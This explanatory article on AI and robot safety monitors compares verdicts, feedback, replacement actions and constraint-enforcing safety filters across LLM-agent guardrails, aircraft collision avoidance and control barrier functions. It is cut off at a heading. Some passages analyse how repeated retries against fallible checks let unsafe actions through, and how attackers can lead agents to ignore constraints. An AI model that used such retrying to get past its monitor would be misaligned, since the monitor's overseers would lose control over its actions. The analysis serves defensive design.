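# Safety monitors that emit constraints instead of allow or block verdicts

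## What a safety monitor can return

A safety monitor checks what an AI system or robot is about to do and can step in before the action takes effect. It runs separately from the system it checks, which researchers usually call the agent. The agent might be a neural network flying a drone, a robot's planner, or a language model that sends email and makes purchases through software tools. Aerospace engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance, while reinforcement-learning researchers call the monitor a shield and developers of language-model products call it a guardrail. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers can generally verify a separate safety mechanism more easily than a complicated controller, and they don't have to repeat the work whenever the controller changes.

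Most monitors for language models either allow or block a proposed action. Control engineers more often build monitors that use constraints, which are machine-readable restrictions on what the agent may do next, such as a region to avoid, a list of forbidden actions or a limit on speed or spending. A constraint lets the agent continue its task within the restriction, instead of making it stop or try something else as a block would. This may improve safety or may only keep tasks going that a block would have ended, depending largely on what happens when the agent stops.

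### Five outputs for one purchase

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each tool call of a language-model agent against a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In one example, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, and an agent proposes to spend 70 more. A monitor that catches this overspend could return any of five responses.

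| Output | What the monitor returns | What runs |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Blocked" | Nothing |
| Verdict with feedback | "Blocked: this purchase would exceed the budget" | Nothing, until the agent proposes again |
| Replacement action | A request for approval, which the monitor itself sends to the account holder | The monitor's request |
| Constraint handed to the agent | "Amount at most 40" | Whatever the agent does next with that information |
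| Constraint enforced by a safety filter | "Amount at most 40", applied to the call | A purchase of 40 |

Recent monitors for software agents commonly return feedback. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a rule-based monitor sends back messages, such as a note that a required parameter is missing, and the agent revises its call. After a set number of failed retries, the monitor blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. The monitor in *OSGuard* (2026) attaches a short explanation to each block, and the agent proposes a new action from the same state. Such messages seem to help, since four of the five models that Sankar and colleagues tested completed more tasks with feedback than with a bare denial. There is no sharp line between giving an agent feedback and giving it a constraint. With "over budget", the agent knows which rule it broke but has to guess at an acceptable amount, whereas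 with "at most 40" it knows every acceptable amount.

An agent given a constraint may still propose an action that violates it, either because it misreads the constraint or because an attacker has persuaded it to ignore the constraint. A careful designer therefore also checks the agent's proposed actions against the constraint.

Replacement actions and safety filters can both override the agent's proposed action, and control engineers often use the name "safety filter" for both. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) compares their formulas. A switching design runs the agent's command if the resulting state stays in the safe set, and otherwise runs a ready-made backup command. An optimization design runs the command with the smallest squared distance from the agent's command among those that satisfy the constraints. Reserving "safety filter" for the optimization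 design and its relatives distinguishes the two. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system belongs with the replacement actions, because it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g regardless of the pilot's stick input. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the same idea to generative AI, with a fallback policy that supplies a recovery action where an ordinary guardrail would refuse.

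The distance between a proposed action and an edited one is easy to define for a speed or a steering angle but awkward for a purchase. If an item costs 70, a payment of 40 buys nothing. Sankar and colleagues therefore add a condition that specifies which edits preserve the user's intent, and they reduce the amount only when the task allows a smaller one. On recorded denials, their search found a provably permitted edit for 88 of the 252 calls that had failed because of an argument value, in a median of 2 milliseconds. The live monitor does not yet use this search.

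### Inside a refusal classifier

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is a typical monitor that returns verdicts. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to classify text as safe or unsafe. The prompt has four parts: the task (judge the user's message or the assistant's reply), a numbered list of unsafe categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the output format. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token (the unit of text a language model produces in one step). After "unsafe", it lists the violated categories on a new line. The probability of the first token also serves as a score, so an operator can make the classifier stricter or more lenient by changing a threshold.

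Meta's red team, which probes models for weaknesses, labelled the 13,997 examples in the dataset. In some of the training examples, the researchers deleted the violated categories from the prompt and changed the label to "safe", which trained the model to judge only by the categories listed in the prompt. An operator can therefore change the policy by editing that list. The surrounding application, rather than the classifier, withholds messages, based on the first word of the classifier's output. The violated categories in the output provide limited feedback, since they identify the broken rule but not what would pass.

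### Testing one action, or describing them all

The present state s is everything relevant about the agent and its surroundings, and the permitted set A(s) is all actions that satisfy the constraints in that state. For example, with 40 units left in the budget, A(s) contains every purchase of 40 units or less. A monitor can return a verdict on whether a proposed action a belongs to A(s), or a constraint that describes A(s) itself.

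*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) uses a strict definition, under which an action belongs to the set only if the next state is safe for every disturbance the designer considers possible. The definition of "safe" has to account for more than the next instant. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but cannot brake in time. For a vehicle that can slow by at most 1 m/s every second, their formula gives a maximum safe speed of √(2D) m/s at a distance of D metres, so 2 m/s at 2 m.

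Ramnauth and colleagues also argue that classification provides a diagnostic signal but no enforcement. That is true of a classifier whose output is only logged. But a monitor that blocks every action outside A(s) keeps the agent inside that set as strictly as any filter does, as long as doing nothing is permitted.

An agent that gets only verdicts can still find the edge of the set by guessing: 70, then 60, then 50. Guessing has a price when the checks are fallible, and Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work it out. Suppose each check lets an unsafe action through with probability α, independently of the others, and the agent keeps proposing unsafe actions until one passes. The chance that one gets through within k tries is

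1 − (1 − α)^k.

If each check has a 5% chance (α) of passing an unsafe action and errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty. Ordinary retrying is enough to cause this, even without bad intent. If the checks all err together, the risk stays at 5% however often the agent retries. The proposed remedy is to bound the probability that the whole set of allowed actions contains any unsafe one, before the agent picks from it. Provided the agent can't bypass the monitor, its choice can't raise the risk above that bound, and a poor agent only reduces task success.

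When A(s) is empty, the constraints are infeasible in state s, and the system needs a fallback such as braking or asking a person. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists a fallback among the basic requirements of a safety filter, along with feasible corrective actions and up-to-date state estimates.

### A robot and a wall

A robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall. Its speed toward the wall, in metres per second, may not exceed its distance from the wall in metres minus 0.5. Engineers derive caps of this kind from control barrier functions. At 1.5 m from the wall, the robot may move at up to 1 m/s, and at 0.5 m it may not advance at all. Its goal is 0.7 m from the wall, and its crude controller always commands 1.5 m/s. For simplicity, the robot can change speed instantly.

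Far from the wall, the monitor permits the command. At 2.0 m, the cap drops to exactly 1.5 m/s, and any closer the command falls outside A(s). A blocking monitor halts the robot there. The controller keeps sending the same command and the monitor keeps blocking it, so the robot stays permanently 1.3 m short of the goal. Feedback would not help, because this controller cannot use it.

Now give a safety filter the same permitted set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) calls a filter perfect if it leaves every permitted action unchanged and turns every other action into a permitted one. A filter that lowers the speed to the cap does both. Let g be the robot's distance from the 0.5 m line. At the moment the filter first acts, g is 1.5 m, and from then on the robot's speed equals g, so the gap shrinks exponentially:

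g(t) = 1.5 e^(−t).

The goal is where g is 0.2 m. The robot reaches it after ln(1.5/0.2) ≈ 2.0 seconds, having slowed to 0.2 m/s, and it never crosses the line.

### When a constraint can reduce harm

Neither robot came too close to the wall, so compared with blocking, the filter let the robot finish its task but added no safety. More generally, if two monitors have the same permitted set and stopping is harmless, a monitor that constrains the agent can prevent at most as much harm as one that blocks it and ends the task. Its only advantage is the tasks it saves. The two runs are identical until the agent first proposes an action outside the set. The blocked agent then stops and, by assumption, harms nobody, while the constrained agent keeps acting and can still run into any hazard the set doesn't account for. Here, the filtered robot drives another 1.3 m. If a loose cable lies across that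 stretch and no rule covers cables, only the filtered robot runs over it.

That advantage may still be quite valuable. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) want spacecraft monitors to modify commands where they can, because test windows in orbit are short and entering "safe mode" effectively stops the mission. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, applies a similar rule to software. Its options range from allowing and warning, through restricting an action's scope, to blocking and escalating, and its template selects the lowest-cost intervention that prevents the harm.

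The weak point of the argument is its assumption that stopping is safe. An aeroplane in flight cannot stop. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds before the collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive. A monitor that could only reject the pilot's inputs would have had nothing useful to reject. Household robots face slower versions of the same problem. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated home for testing them, includes a smoke alarm and a water leak that continue to develop after the agent stops. An agent that stops while a pan is still heating fails once the pan ignites. A monitor that forbids touching the pan but lets the agent turn the stove's knob could prevent a fire that a plain block would allow.

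Even then, the constraint helps only if the agent chooses a useful action from those still permitted. A constraint that forbids touching the pan normally still permits standing idle. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes that existing monitors for language-model agents focus on whether the agent is doing something forbidden and overlook duties it fails to fulfill. To express a duty, designers have to forbid inaction, which few think to do. If the agent is incapacitated or hostile, a replacement action works better than a constraint.

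Constraints can also reduce harm in two less direct ways. First, a set computed once can be safer than a series of verdicts if the checks are fallible and a block prompts the agent to try again, because of the inflation that Wan and colleagues describe. Second, a monitor that interferes less may protect more simply because people leave it running. In their 2021 tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues recount that one pilot expected a single false pull-up to make pilots switch off the collision avoidance system. Its designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third.

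### Harm, false positives and completion

The harm rate is the share of trials in which the harm happens. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures it over unsafe instructions and counts a trial only if the simulated world ends in the harmful state. The paper separates this from the bypass rate, the share of unsafe trials in which the monitor never intervened, because a robot can receive a dangerous order and then fail to carry it out. The false positive rate is the share of safe actions or tasks against which the monitor intervened. The safe completion rate is the share of safely achievable tasks that the agent finishes without causing harm. Comparing it with the same agent's rate without a monitor shows how many fewer tasks the agent completes safely because of the monitor.

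The false positive rate is a poor measure of lost tasks. The blocking monitor at the wall never stopped a permitted action, so its false positive rate per action is zero, yet the robot fails to reach any goal between 0.5 m and 2.0 m from the wall. Those failures are needless abandonment, because the robot could have finished safely. Failing to reach a goal 0.4 m from the wall is not needless, and the filter would rightly leave that task unfinished too.

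Harm and task completion have to be reported together because either is trivial to perfect alone. A monitor can eliminate harm by blocking everything, as long as stopping is harmless, or avoid disrupting any task by allowing everything. Real monitors fall between these extremes, sometimes close to one of them. In one read-only deployment of LEANGUARD, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

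Part of this trade-off is unavoidable. Wan and colleagues consider two situations that look alike to the sensors, where an action is safe in only one of them. They prove that three numbers add up to at least 1: the probability of permitting the action where it is unsafe, the probability of withholding it where it is safe, and a score from 0 to 1 for how well the observations distinguish the two situations. If a robot's sensors cannot distinguish a glass door from an open doorway, the score is 0, so a monitor that lets the robot through open doorways 90% of the time will also let it drive into the glass at least 90% of the time.

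Evaluations should also measure how often the agent completes tasks safely. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested a monitor that predicts the consequences of each action and sends risky ones back for revision. On simulated household tasks without the monitor, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 96.2% of runs, but only 20.4% of runs were confirmed as both successful and safe. With the monitor, the success rate fell to 92.6% and the rate of confirmed safe success rose to 33.0%, so measuring task success alone would have shown only the decline.

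## Permitted climb and descent rates in aircraft collision avoidance

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) on airliners leaves the pilots in control, unlike the F-16's system, which takes over the controls. TCAS II tracks nearby aircraft, and when a collision looks likely, it shows the crew which rates of climb and descent to avoid and, if they need to change course, which to fly. It entered regular airline service in 1990, and about 30,000 aircraft carried it by 2024, according to *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial* (Suchy, 2024). The agent here is a human crew, and radar recordings show how crews respond to a constraint when they have only seconds to act on it.

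TCAS II is a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart, so its designers made it independent of the ground. It doesn't use the controller's instructions or the autopilot's settings. A controller's mistake therefore can't corrupt its calculations, but TCAS II also can't predict when a climbing aircraft is about to level off.

### Finding a threat

About once a second, TCAS II sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft. Their replies give their distance and altitude, and successive replies give the speed at which they are closing. The US Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA, explains the next step in a 2011 introduction to the system. TCAS II estimates the time to closest approach, called tau, as

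τ = r / v,

where r is the straight-line distance between the two aircraft and v is their closing speed. Above 20,000 feet, the threshold for an advisory that the crew must follow is 35 seconds. Two jets closing at 900 knots cover a nautical mile every four seconds, so they reach the threshold 8.75 nautical miles apart. An earlier alert, at 48 seconds, only prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft.

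This estimate fails when aircraft converge slowly. Two aircraft flying almost side by side, one nautical mile apart and closing at 20 knots, have a tau of three minutes, yet a turn by either could bring them together much sooner. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the organisation that coordinates European air traffic management, describes the correction:

τ = (r − D²/r) / v.

D is a safety distance, set at 1.1 nautical miles for altitudes above 20,000 feet. For the two jets, the correction adds less than 0.2 nautical miles to the alerting distance. But when r shrinks to D, the numerator becomes zero, and the aircraft pass the test however slowly they are closing.

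The other aircraft counts as a threat only if, in the same second, it is also within about 600 to 800 feet vertically or on course to reach the same altitude within a set time. A further filter suppresses the advisory if the two aircraft will clearly pass far apart horizontally.

### Choosing the weakest sufficient limit

TCAS II uses only vertical manoeuvres, because it measures the direction of other aircraft too crudely to recommend turns. It first projects what would happen if the crew climbed or descended at 1,500 feet per minute, assuming that they react within five seconds and then accelerate at a quarter of g. It normally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation at closest approach, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can reach a target separation without doing so. The target ranges from 300 feet at low altitude to 700 feet at the highest altitudes.

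It then looks for the least disruptive vertical speed that still reaches the target. The safety filter at the wall likewise slowed the robot no more than necessary.

Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute toward an aircraft flying level 1,100 feet above it, with 33 seconds to closest approach. If nothing changes, they will be at the same altitude at that point. The target separation is 600 feet. With the assumed acceleration, the possible limits work out as follows.

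| Climb limited to | Separation if the pilot reacts in 5 seconds | Separation if the pilot reacts in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft/min | 450 ft | 370 ft |
| 500 ft/min | 660 ft | 540 ft |
| 0 ft/min | 860 ft | 700 ft |

On the standard assumption of five seconds, 500 feet per minute is the weakest limit that suffices.

If the other aircraft also carries TCAS II, the two systems constrain each other. The first to choose a direction sends a message such as "do not pass above", and the second must then take the other direction. When both pick the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

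TCAS II issues no advisory when none is likely to provide adequate separation. Avoiding traffic can also conflict with avoiding the ground, and the designers decided in advance that avoiding the ground takes priority. The system stops issuing descend advisories when the aircraft is less than about 1,100 feet above the ground, and stops issuing any advisories below about 1,000 feet. A terrain warning also cancels any advisory in progress. However, false satellite-navigation signals can set off terrain warnings in an aircraft cruising high above any terrain, and those warnings suppress its collision advisories.

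### Red and green arcs

A preventive advisory forbids a range of vertical speeds that the aircraft is not currently using, so the crew only has to stay out of that range. A corrective advisory forbids the current vertical speed, so the crew has to change it. A ban on climbing, for example, is preventive for a level aircraft and corrective for a climbing one. In the notation of permitted sets, the crew's current action is inside A(s) when the advisory is preventive and outside it when the advisory is corrective.

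The vertical speed indicator marks the forbidden speeds in red. For a corrective advisory, it also marks the required speeds in green.

| Advisory | Spoken words | Vertical speed to fly | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb (preventive) | "Monitor vertical speed" | Level or descending | Red |
| Limit climb to 1,000 ft/min (preventive) | "Monitor vertical speed" | Descending, level or climbing at up to 1,000 ft/min | Red |
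| Level off from a climb (corrective) | "Level off, level off" | 0 ft/min | Red and green |
| Climb (corrective) | "Climb, climb" | Climbing at 1,500 to 2,000 ft/min | Red and green |

The advisory to climb leaves the crew so little choice that it resembles a replacement action, but the crew still has to carry it out, and on most aircraft nothing enforces it. Airbus sells a function that lets the autopilot fly the advisory, and about a third of its A330s and A320-family aircraft operated with it in September 2021.

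A European radar study from the late 2010s recorded only 1,242 initial advisories in just over 9 million flight hours, or one every 7,250 hours. Of these, 64% were advisories to level off, and more than half of those came while the aircraft was climbing or descending faster than 2,000 feet per minute. Many of these crews would have levelled off anyway at their assigned altitude. EUROCONTROL classes an advisory above 10,000 feet as a nuisance unless, without the system, the aircraft would have come within 2 nautical miles horizontally and 750 feet vertically at the same time. Crews can't judge this in flight, so they have to follow nuisance advisories too.

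These false positives usually disrupt a flight only briefly. The average advisory lasts 25 seconds, after which the crew returns to its assigned altitude. More disruptive cases include unnecessary advisories during approaches to parallel runways, some of which have made crews abandon a landing and go around.

### Why "adjust" became "level off"

Until version 7.1, whose standard dates from 2008, TCAS II could tell a climbing crew to limit its climb to 2,000, 1,000 or 500 feet per minute, or to stop climbing. The spoken advisory for each was "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". The words didn't specify a direction, so the pilot had to find it on the display. The correct response was always to reduce the vertical speed, but some pilots increased it and flew closer to the other aircraft. A EUROCONTROL project identified 15 such opposite responses in French airspace during 2004 and 2005, though without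 a total for comparison this doesn't give an error rate. Other crews reduced their vertical speed as instructed but flew through their assigned altitude, which sometimes triggered an advisory for the next aircraft above or below.

Version 7.1 replaced all of these corrective limits with a limit of zero and the words "Level off, level off". Pilots level off on every flight, so the manoeuvre is familiar, but the FAA acknowledges that the limit is stronger than necessary and calls it an exception to the rule of choosing the least disruptive advisory. The FAA also expected somewhat more deviations from assigned altitudes and more level-offs that would surprise controllers.

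In the example above, the older version would have limited the climb to 500 feet per minute, whereas version 7.1 orders the crew to level off. The stricter limit also leaves more room for a slow reaction. If the pilot takes ten seconds to respond, levelling off still gives 700 feet of separation, but the weaker limit gives less than the 600-foot target. The FAA justifies the change by its clarity and doesn't mention this margin, but both are reasons to choose a restriction that the recipient can act on quickly over the weakest possible one.

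It is harder to say how much the new wording helped. The FAA reported in 2011 that wrong-way responses had become rare, but it credited earlier improvements to the logic and training, and version 7.1 was only then coming into use. The European radar data is more recent and less encouraging. Crews were correctly following advisories that required a response in 55% of cases after eight seconds and 54% after twelve. The other responses were too weak, excessive or in the wrong direction. A weak response may still help, so not all of these advisories necessarily failed. Even so, crews often don't respond in the way assumed in the calculation, although they are trained and legally required to comply.

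Noncompliance is especially dangerous when the other aircraft's advisory depends on compliance. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 were converging over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS II issued a climb advisory to the Tupolev and a descend advisory to the Boeing. A controller who didn't know about the advisories instructed the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they did. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory and also descended, and the collision killed 71 people. Version 7.0 of TCAS II could reverse a failing advisory, but not while two converging aircraft remained within 100 feet of each other's altitude. Version 7.1 detects this situation and reverses the complying crew's advisory if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the closest approach.

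### ACAS X and the price of an alert

TCAS II relies on rules and thresholds that engineers wrote by hand. The FAA has funded a successor, ACAS X, since 2009. The version for large aircraft, ACAS Xa, uses a table of costs that engineers compute in advance. They first build a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, then assign a cost to each undesirable outcome, such as a collision, an unnecessary alert or a reversed advisory. The calculation treats the encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the present state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. In its standard form, the cost of taking action a in state s is

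Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′).

Here c is the immediate cost and P is the probability of moving to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, and taking the minimum means assuming that the system then chooses the lowest-cost action a′. Dynamic programming solves the equation backwards in time from closest approach, where the outcome is known.

In flight, ACAS Xa estimates a probability distribution over the possible positions and speeds of both aircraft, because its sensors are imperfect. It uses the distribution to look up a penalty for each action, including issuing no advisory. It then adds further penalties for circumstances such as low altitude and chooses the action with the lowest total. In an example with invented numbers, a collision has a penalty of 10,000 and an advisory has a penalty of 10. An advisory that lowers the chance of collision from 0.3%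 to 0.1% reduces the expected collision penalty by 20, so the system issues it. If the advisory would only lower the chance from 0.10% to 0.05%, the reduction is 5, which is less than the advisory's own penalty, so the system issues no advisory.

A European validation study compared ACAS Xa with TCAS II version 7.1 in simulation. The usual measure is the risk ratio, which divides the collision risk with the system by the risk without it. For the decision logic alone, excluding faults such as poor surveillance, the ratio was 4.9% for TCAS II and either 4.2% or 3.7% for ACAS Xa, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast its satellite-derived position. In the study, the improvement was 16% to 24% when pilots followed their advisories, and about 47% when one pilot didn't. The first improvement is small in absolute terms. Of every 100 collisions that would happen without any system, about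 five remain with TCAS II and about four with ACAS Xa.

The reduction in alerts is much larger. Over 12 million simulated flight hours, advisories fell about 60%, from 1,624 with TCAS II to 638 with ACAS Xa. The baseline seems realistic, since one advisory every 7,400 hours is close to the rate that radar recorded in real traffic. FAA studies found a similar pattern. ACAS Xa was 20% safer than TCAS II in a model of US encounters and issued 65% fewer alerts on recorded US radar tracks. ACAS Xa removed 97% of the preventive advisories. It also has no preventive limits of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 feet per minute, so the only preventive limit it can impose is zero feet per minute.

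TCAS II performed better than ACAS Xa on some measures. ACAS Xa issued advisories in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS II, although the encounters without an advisory all involved very slow convergence, and there was no loss of safety from them in the simulations. TCAS II was also more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system. None of these figures comes from airline operations. European regulators approved ACAS Xa in March 2025, but a month later EUROCONTROL still considered it unclear when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe.

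### Limits of the comparison with AI agents

The precomputed part of ACAS Xa's table has only five inputs: the time to closest approach, the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft and the current advisory. If each had 20 possible values, the table would need 3.2 million rows. With ten inputs it would need about ten trillion, and an agent that handles email, files and payments must consider far more than ten facts. Engineers also know how aircraft move, and an airliner can't change its altitude by a thousand feet in a second, so a 35-second forecast is useful. A software agent can delete a folder or send a payment in a single step, and no comparable physical law limits what it does next.

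Pilots also differ from language-model agents, which may misread advice or ignore it. Pilots practise their responses in simulators, and international rules give a TCAS II advisory priority over a controller's instruction. Even so, pilots responded correctly only about half the time.

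## Control barrier functions on a moving robot

Every command to a robot's motors passes through software, so a monitor can enforce a constraint there without relying on a crew to follow it. Engineers often compute the constraint with a control barrier function, which converts a description of where the robot may be into a limit on what it may do next, such as the speed cap at the wall. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) lists adaptive cruise control, walking robots and aircraft among the uses, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the method's use on the VISTA F-16, a fighter jet modified for flight research.

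### From a safe region to a limit on commands

The designer describes the safe region with a function h(x), where x is the robot's state (its position and, if relevant, its speed and other quantities). The function is positive inside the region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the robot at the wall, h is the distance to the wall minus 0.5 m.

The designer also needs a model of how the robot moves. The usual form is

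dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where u is the command, f(x) is the change that happens regardless of the command, and g(x) converts the command into motion. By the chain rule, h then changes at the rate

dh/dt = ∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u).

The gradient ∇h points in the direction in which h rises fastest, which for a simple obstacle is straight away from it.

In the 1940s, the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved that a system stays in its safe region exactly when h never falls at the boundary, provided the gradient isn't zero there. On its own, this condition would let the robot approach the line at full speed and then require it to stop dead. Forbidding h to fall anywhere would be far too strict, because the robot could never move closer to the wall. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the modern condition, which lies between these extremes:

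∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the region, α(h) is large and h may fall quickly. At the boundary, α(h) is zero, so h may not fall at all and Nagumo's theorem applies. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant. If the robot always approaches the boundary as fast as permitted, h shrinks exponentially, as it did at the wall, and never reaches zero. If a bump or a modelling error pushes the robot outside the region, h and α(h) become negative. The inequality then requires h to rise, so the robot moves back toward the region.

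For a robot approaching a wall, u is its speed toward the wall, so dh/dt = −u and the inequality becomes u ≤ α(h). Setting α(h) = h gives the speed cap from the earlier example.

The proof assumes an accurate model and a monitor that updates the command continuously. A digital controller updates it at intervals, so designers need to leave some margin.

### The closest permitted command

Suppose the agent requests the command k. The safety filter looks for the permitted command closest to it:

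minimise ½‖u − k‖² subject to ∇h · (f + gu) ≥ −α(h).

This is a quadratic program, which has a squared objective and linear constraints, and computers solve small ones very quickly. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) ran a filter of this type on an electric motor that needs a new command every 150 microseconds, and the slowest calculation took 28 microseconds.

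With one constraint and no limit on the size of the command, a formula gives the answer directly. Let

η = ∇h · (f + gk) + α(h).

If η is zero or positive, the requested command already satisfies the constraint and the filter passes it on unchanged. If η is negative, the filter sends

u = k − η gᵀ∇h / ‖gᵀ∇h‖².

Take a robot whose command is simply its velocity, so that f is zero and g leaves the command as it is. The agent requests (1, 0), or 1 m/s straight ahead, with the second number measuring speed to the left. An obstacle lies ahead and to the right, giving ∇h = (−0.8, 0.6), and α(h) is 0.3. The requested velocity would lower h by 0.8 per second, but the constraint allows only 0.3. Therefore η = −0.5, and because the gradient has length 1,

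u = (1, 0) + 0.5 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.6, 0.3).

The robot slows to 0.6 m/s forward and moves left at 0.3 m/s. If the filter could only slow the robot, it would have to cut the speed to 0.375 m/s. Steering preserves more of the requested motion but takes the robot over floor that the agent didn't choose, which is safe only if h accounts for whatever is there.

Obstacles also move, so the inequality needs a term for how their motion changes h. If the obstacle's approach alone lowers h by 0.2 per second, the robot's own motion may lower it by only the remaining 0.1, and the filtered velocity becomes (0.44, 0.42). In *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions*, Matias and Silvestre (2026) handle obstacles whose motion the robot knows only roughly. At each measurement, their method computes a region certain to contain the obstacle, given bounds on its motion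 and on the sensor noise. It then projects that region forward until the next measurement and enlarges it by the robot's shape, so the filter can treat the robot as a point. They tested the method in simulation. These methods require someone to write down h, although researchers have begun to build barriers for robot arms from the output of a vision-language model.

### Leaving room to brake

Most robots can't change speed instantly, so the command is closer to an acceleration than a velocity. Let D be the distance to the line the robot must not cross, v its speed toward the line, and b its maximum braking. If h is just D, then dh/dt = −v. The acceleration u doesn't appear in the inequality, so the filter's command can't change whether the robot satisfies the constraint at that instant.

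If a designer nevertheless uses the cap v ≤ D on a robot that travels at 3 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², the filter first acts 3 m from the line. Stopping takes v²/(2b) = 4.5 m, so even with full braking the robot crosses the line and hits the wall half a metre beyond it at 1.4 m/s.

Subtracting the stopping distance fixes this:

h = D − v²/(2b).

Now dh/dt = −v(1 + u/b), which includes the command, and the constraint for a robot moving toward the wall becomes

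u ≤ b(α(h)/v − 1).

With α(h) = h, the robot must stop accelerating when it is 7.5 m from the line and then begin to brake gently. In the worst case, when h is zero, the constraint requires full braking (u ≤ −b). The robot can always brake fully, so this constraint is always feasible on its own.

A simple stopping-distance formula isn't always available. Engineers then often use a higher-order barrier, which applies the inequality twice. They define a second function, ψ = dh/dt + γ₁h, and require dψ/dt ≥ −γ₂ψ. For h = D, this gives

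u ≤ γ₁γ₂D − (γ₁ + γ₂)v.

The constraint now includes the command but not the braking limit. With both constants equal to 1, a robot 3 m from the line and moving toward it at 3 m/s would have to brake at 3 m/s², three times what its brakes can deliver.

### Stalling in front of an obstacle

A filter that keeps a robot safe can still cause needless abandonment of the task. Suppose the obstacle in the velocity example lies directly between the robot and its goal. The gradient is then (−1, 0), and once α(h) is below 1 the filtered velocity is (α(h), 0). The robot has no sideways motion to take it around the obstacle, so it slows and settles in front of it. A monitor that blocked the command would also have left the robot there, so in this case the filter loses its main advantage over a block.

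Control theorists call such a resting point an undesired equilibrium. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that these points can occur only on the boundary of the safe region. For a robot that controls its velocity, they are the points where the requested velocity runs straight into the boundary. Their locations don't depend on α or on which function h describes the region, so tuning α won't remove them.

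Stall points are often unstable, so a robot slightly to one side slides around the obstacle, and a small disturbance frees a robot that has stopped exactly there. A stable stall point is more serious because robots from a whole surrounding area become stuck there. For motion in a plane, Mestres and colleagues show that a bounded obstacle has an odd number of stall points. If there is only one, it is a saddle point, which is unstable. If there are three, two are saddle points and the third can trap robots. Inside a bounded safe region, the number is even, possibly zero, and half are saddle points.

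Every smooth controller has at least one stall point around an obstacle. Robots that start slightly to one side of the head-on line pass the obstacle on that side. If velocity varies smoothly with position, some starting point between the two sides must lead to neither route. The best achievable result is therefore a single unstable stall point.

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get closer to that result. The method trains the agent's controller together with α and the weights that define the "closest" command. Each training step simulates the filtered robot from many starting positions and adjusts these parameters so that more runs approach the goal quickly. The tests used a point robot that controls its velocity.

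| Safe region | Stable stall points before training | Stable stall points after training |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a disk | 1 | 0 |
| Outside one round obstacle | 1 | 0 |
| A box with five elliptical obstacles | 3 | 0 |

After training, every simulated run reached the goal without leaving the safe region. The filter's safety is proven, but the absence of stable stall points was only observed in these runs. The method also requires changing the agent, so it loses one convenience of a separate monitor. In some layouts, training cannot remove every stable stall point. Mestres and colleagues construct an obstacle with an inward-curving boundary where one remains for every controller that would reach the goal without the filter.

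A filtered robot can also fail to reach its goal by circling forever or moving ever further away. Mestres and colleagues give conditions under which suitable filter parameters prevent endless circling in a plane and keep the robot within a bounded area. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* derives conditions for the simpler case of a linear system with one flat boundary, including some under which the robot reaches its goal from every starting point.

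Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, identify a more dangerous failure. A barrier constrains only some of the quantities in the robot's state, and the filter's corrections can make the others grow without limit. For example, a cart balancing a pole might brake for a wall and tip the pole over. The filter would have caused the fall, but h would stay positive, so a designer who checked only h would miss the problem. Choi and colleagues give conditions that rule out this growth. Roughly, corrections that only push the robot back toward safety must also be able to stabilise the quantities that h leaves out.

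### When no command satisfies every constraint

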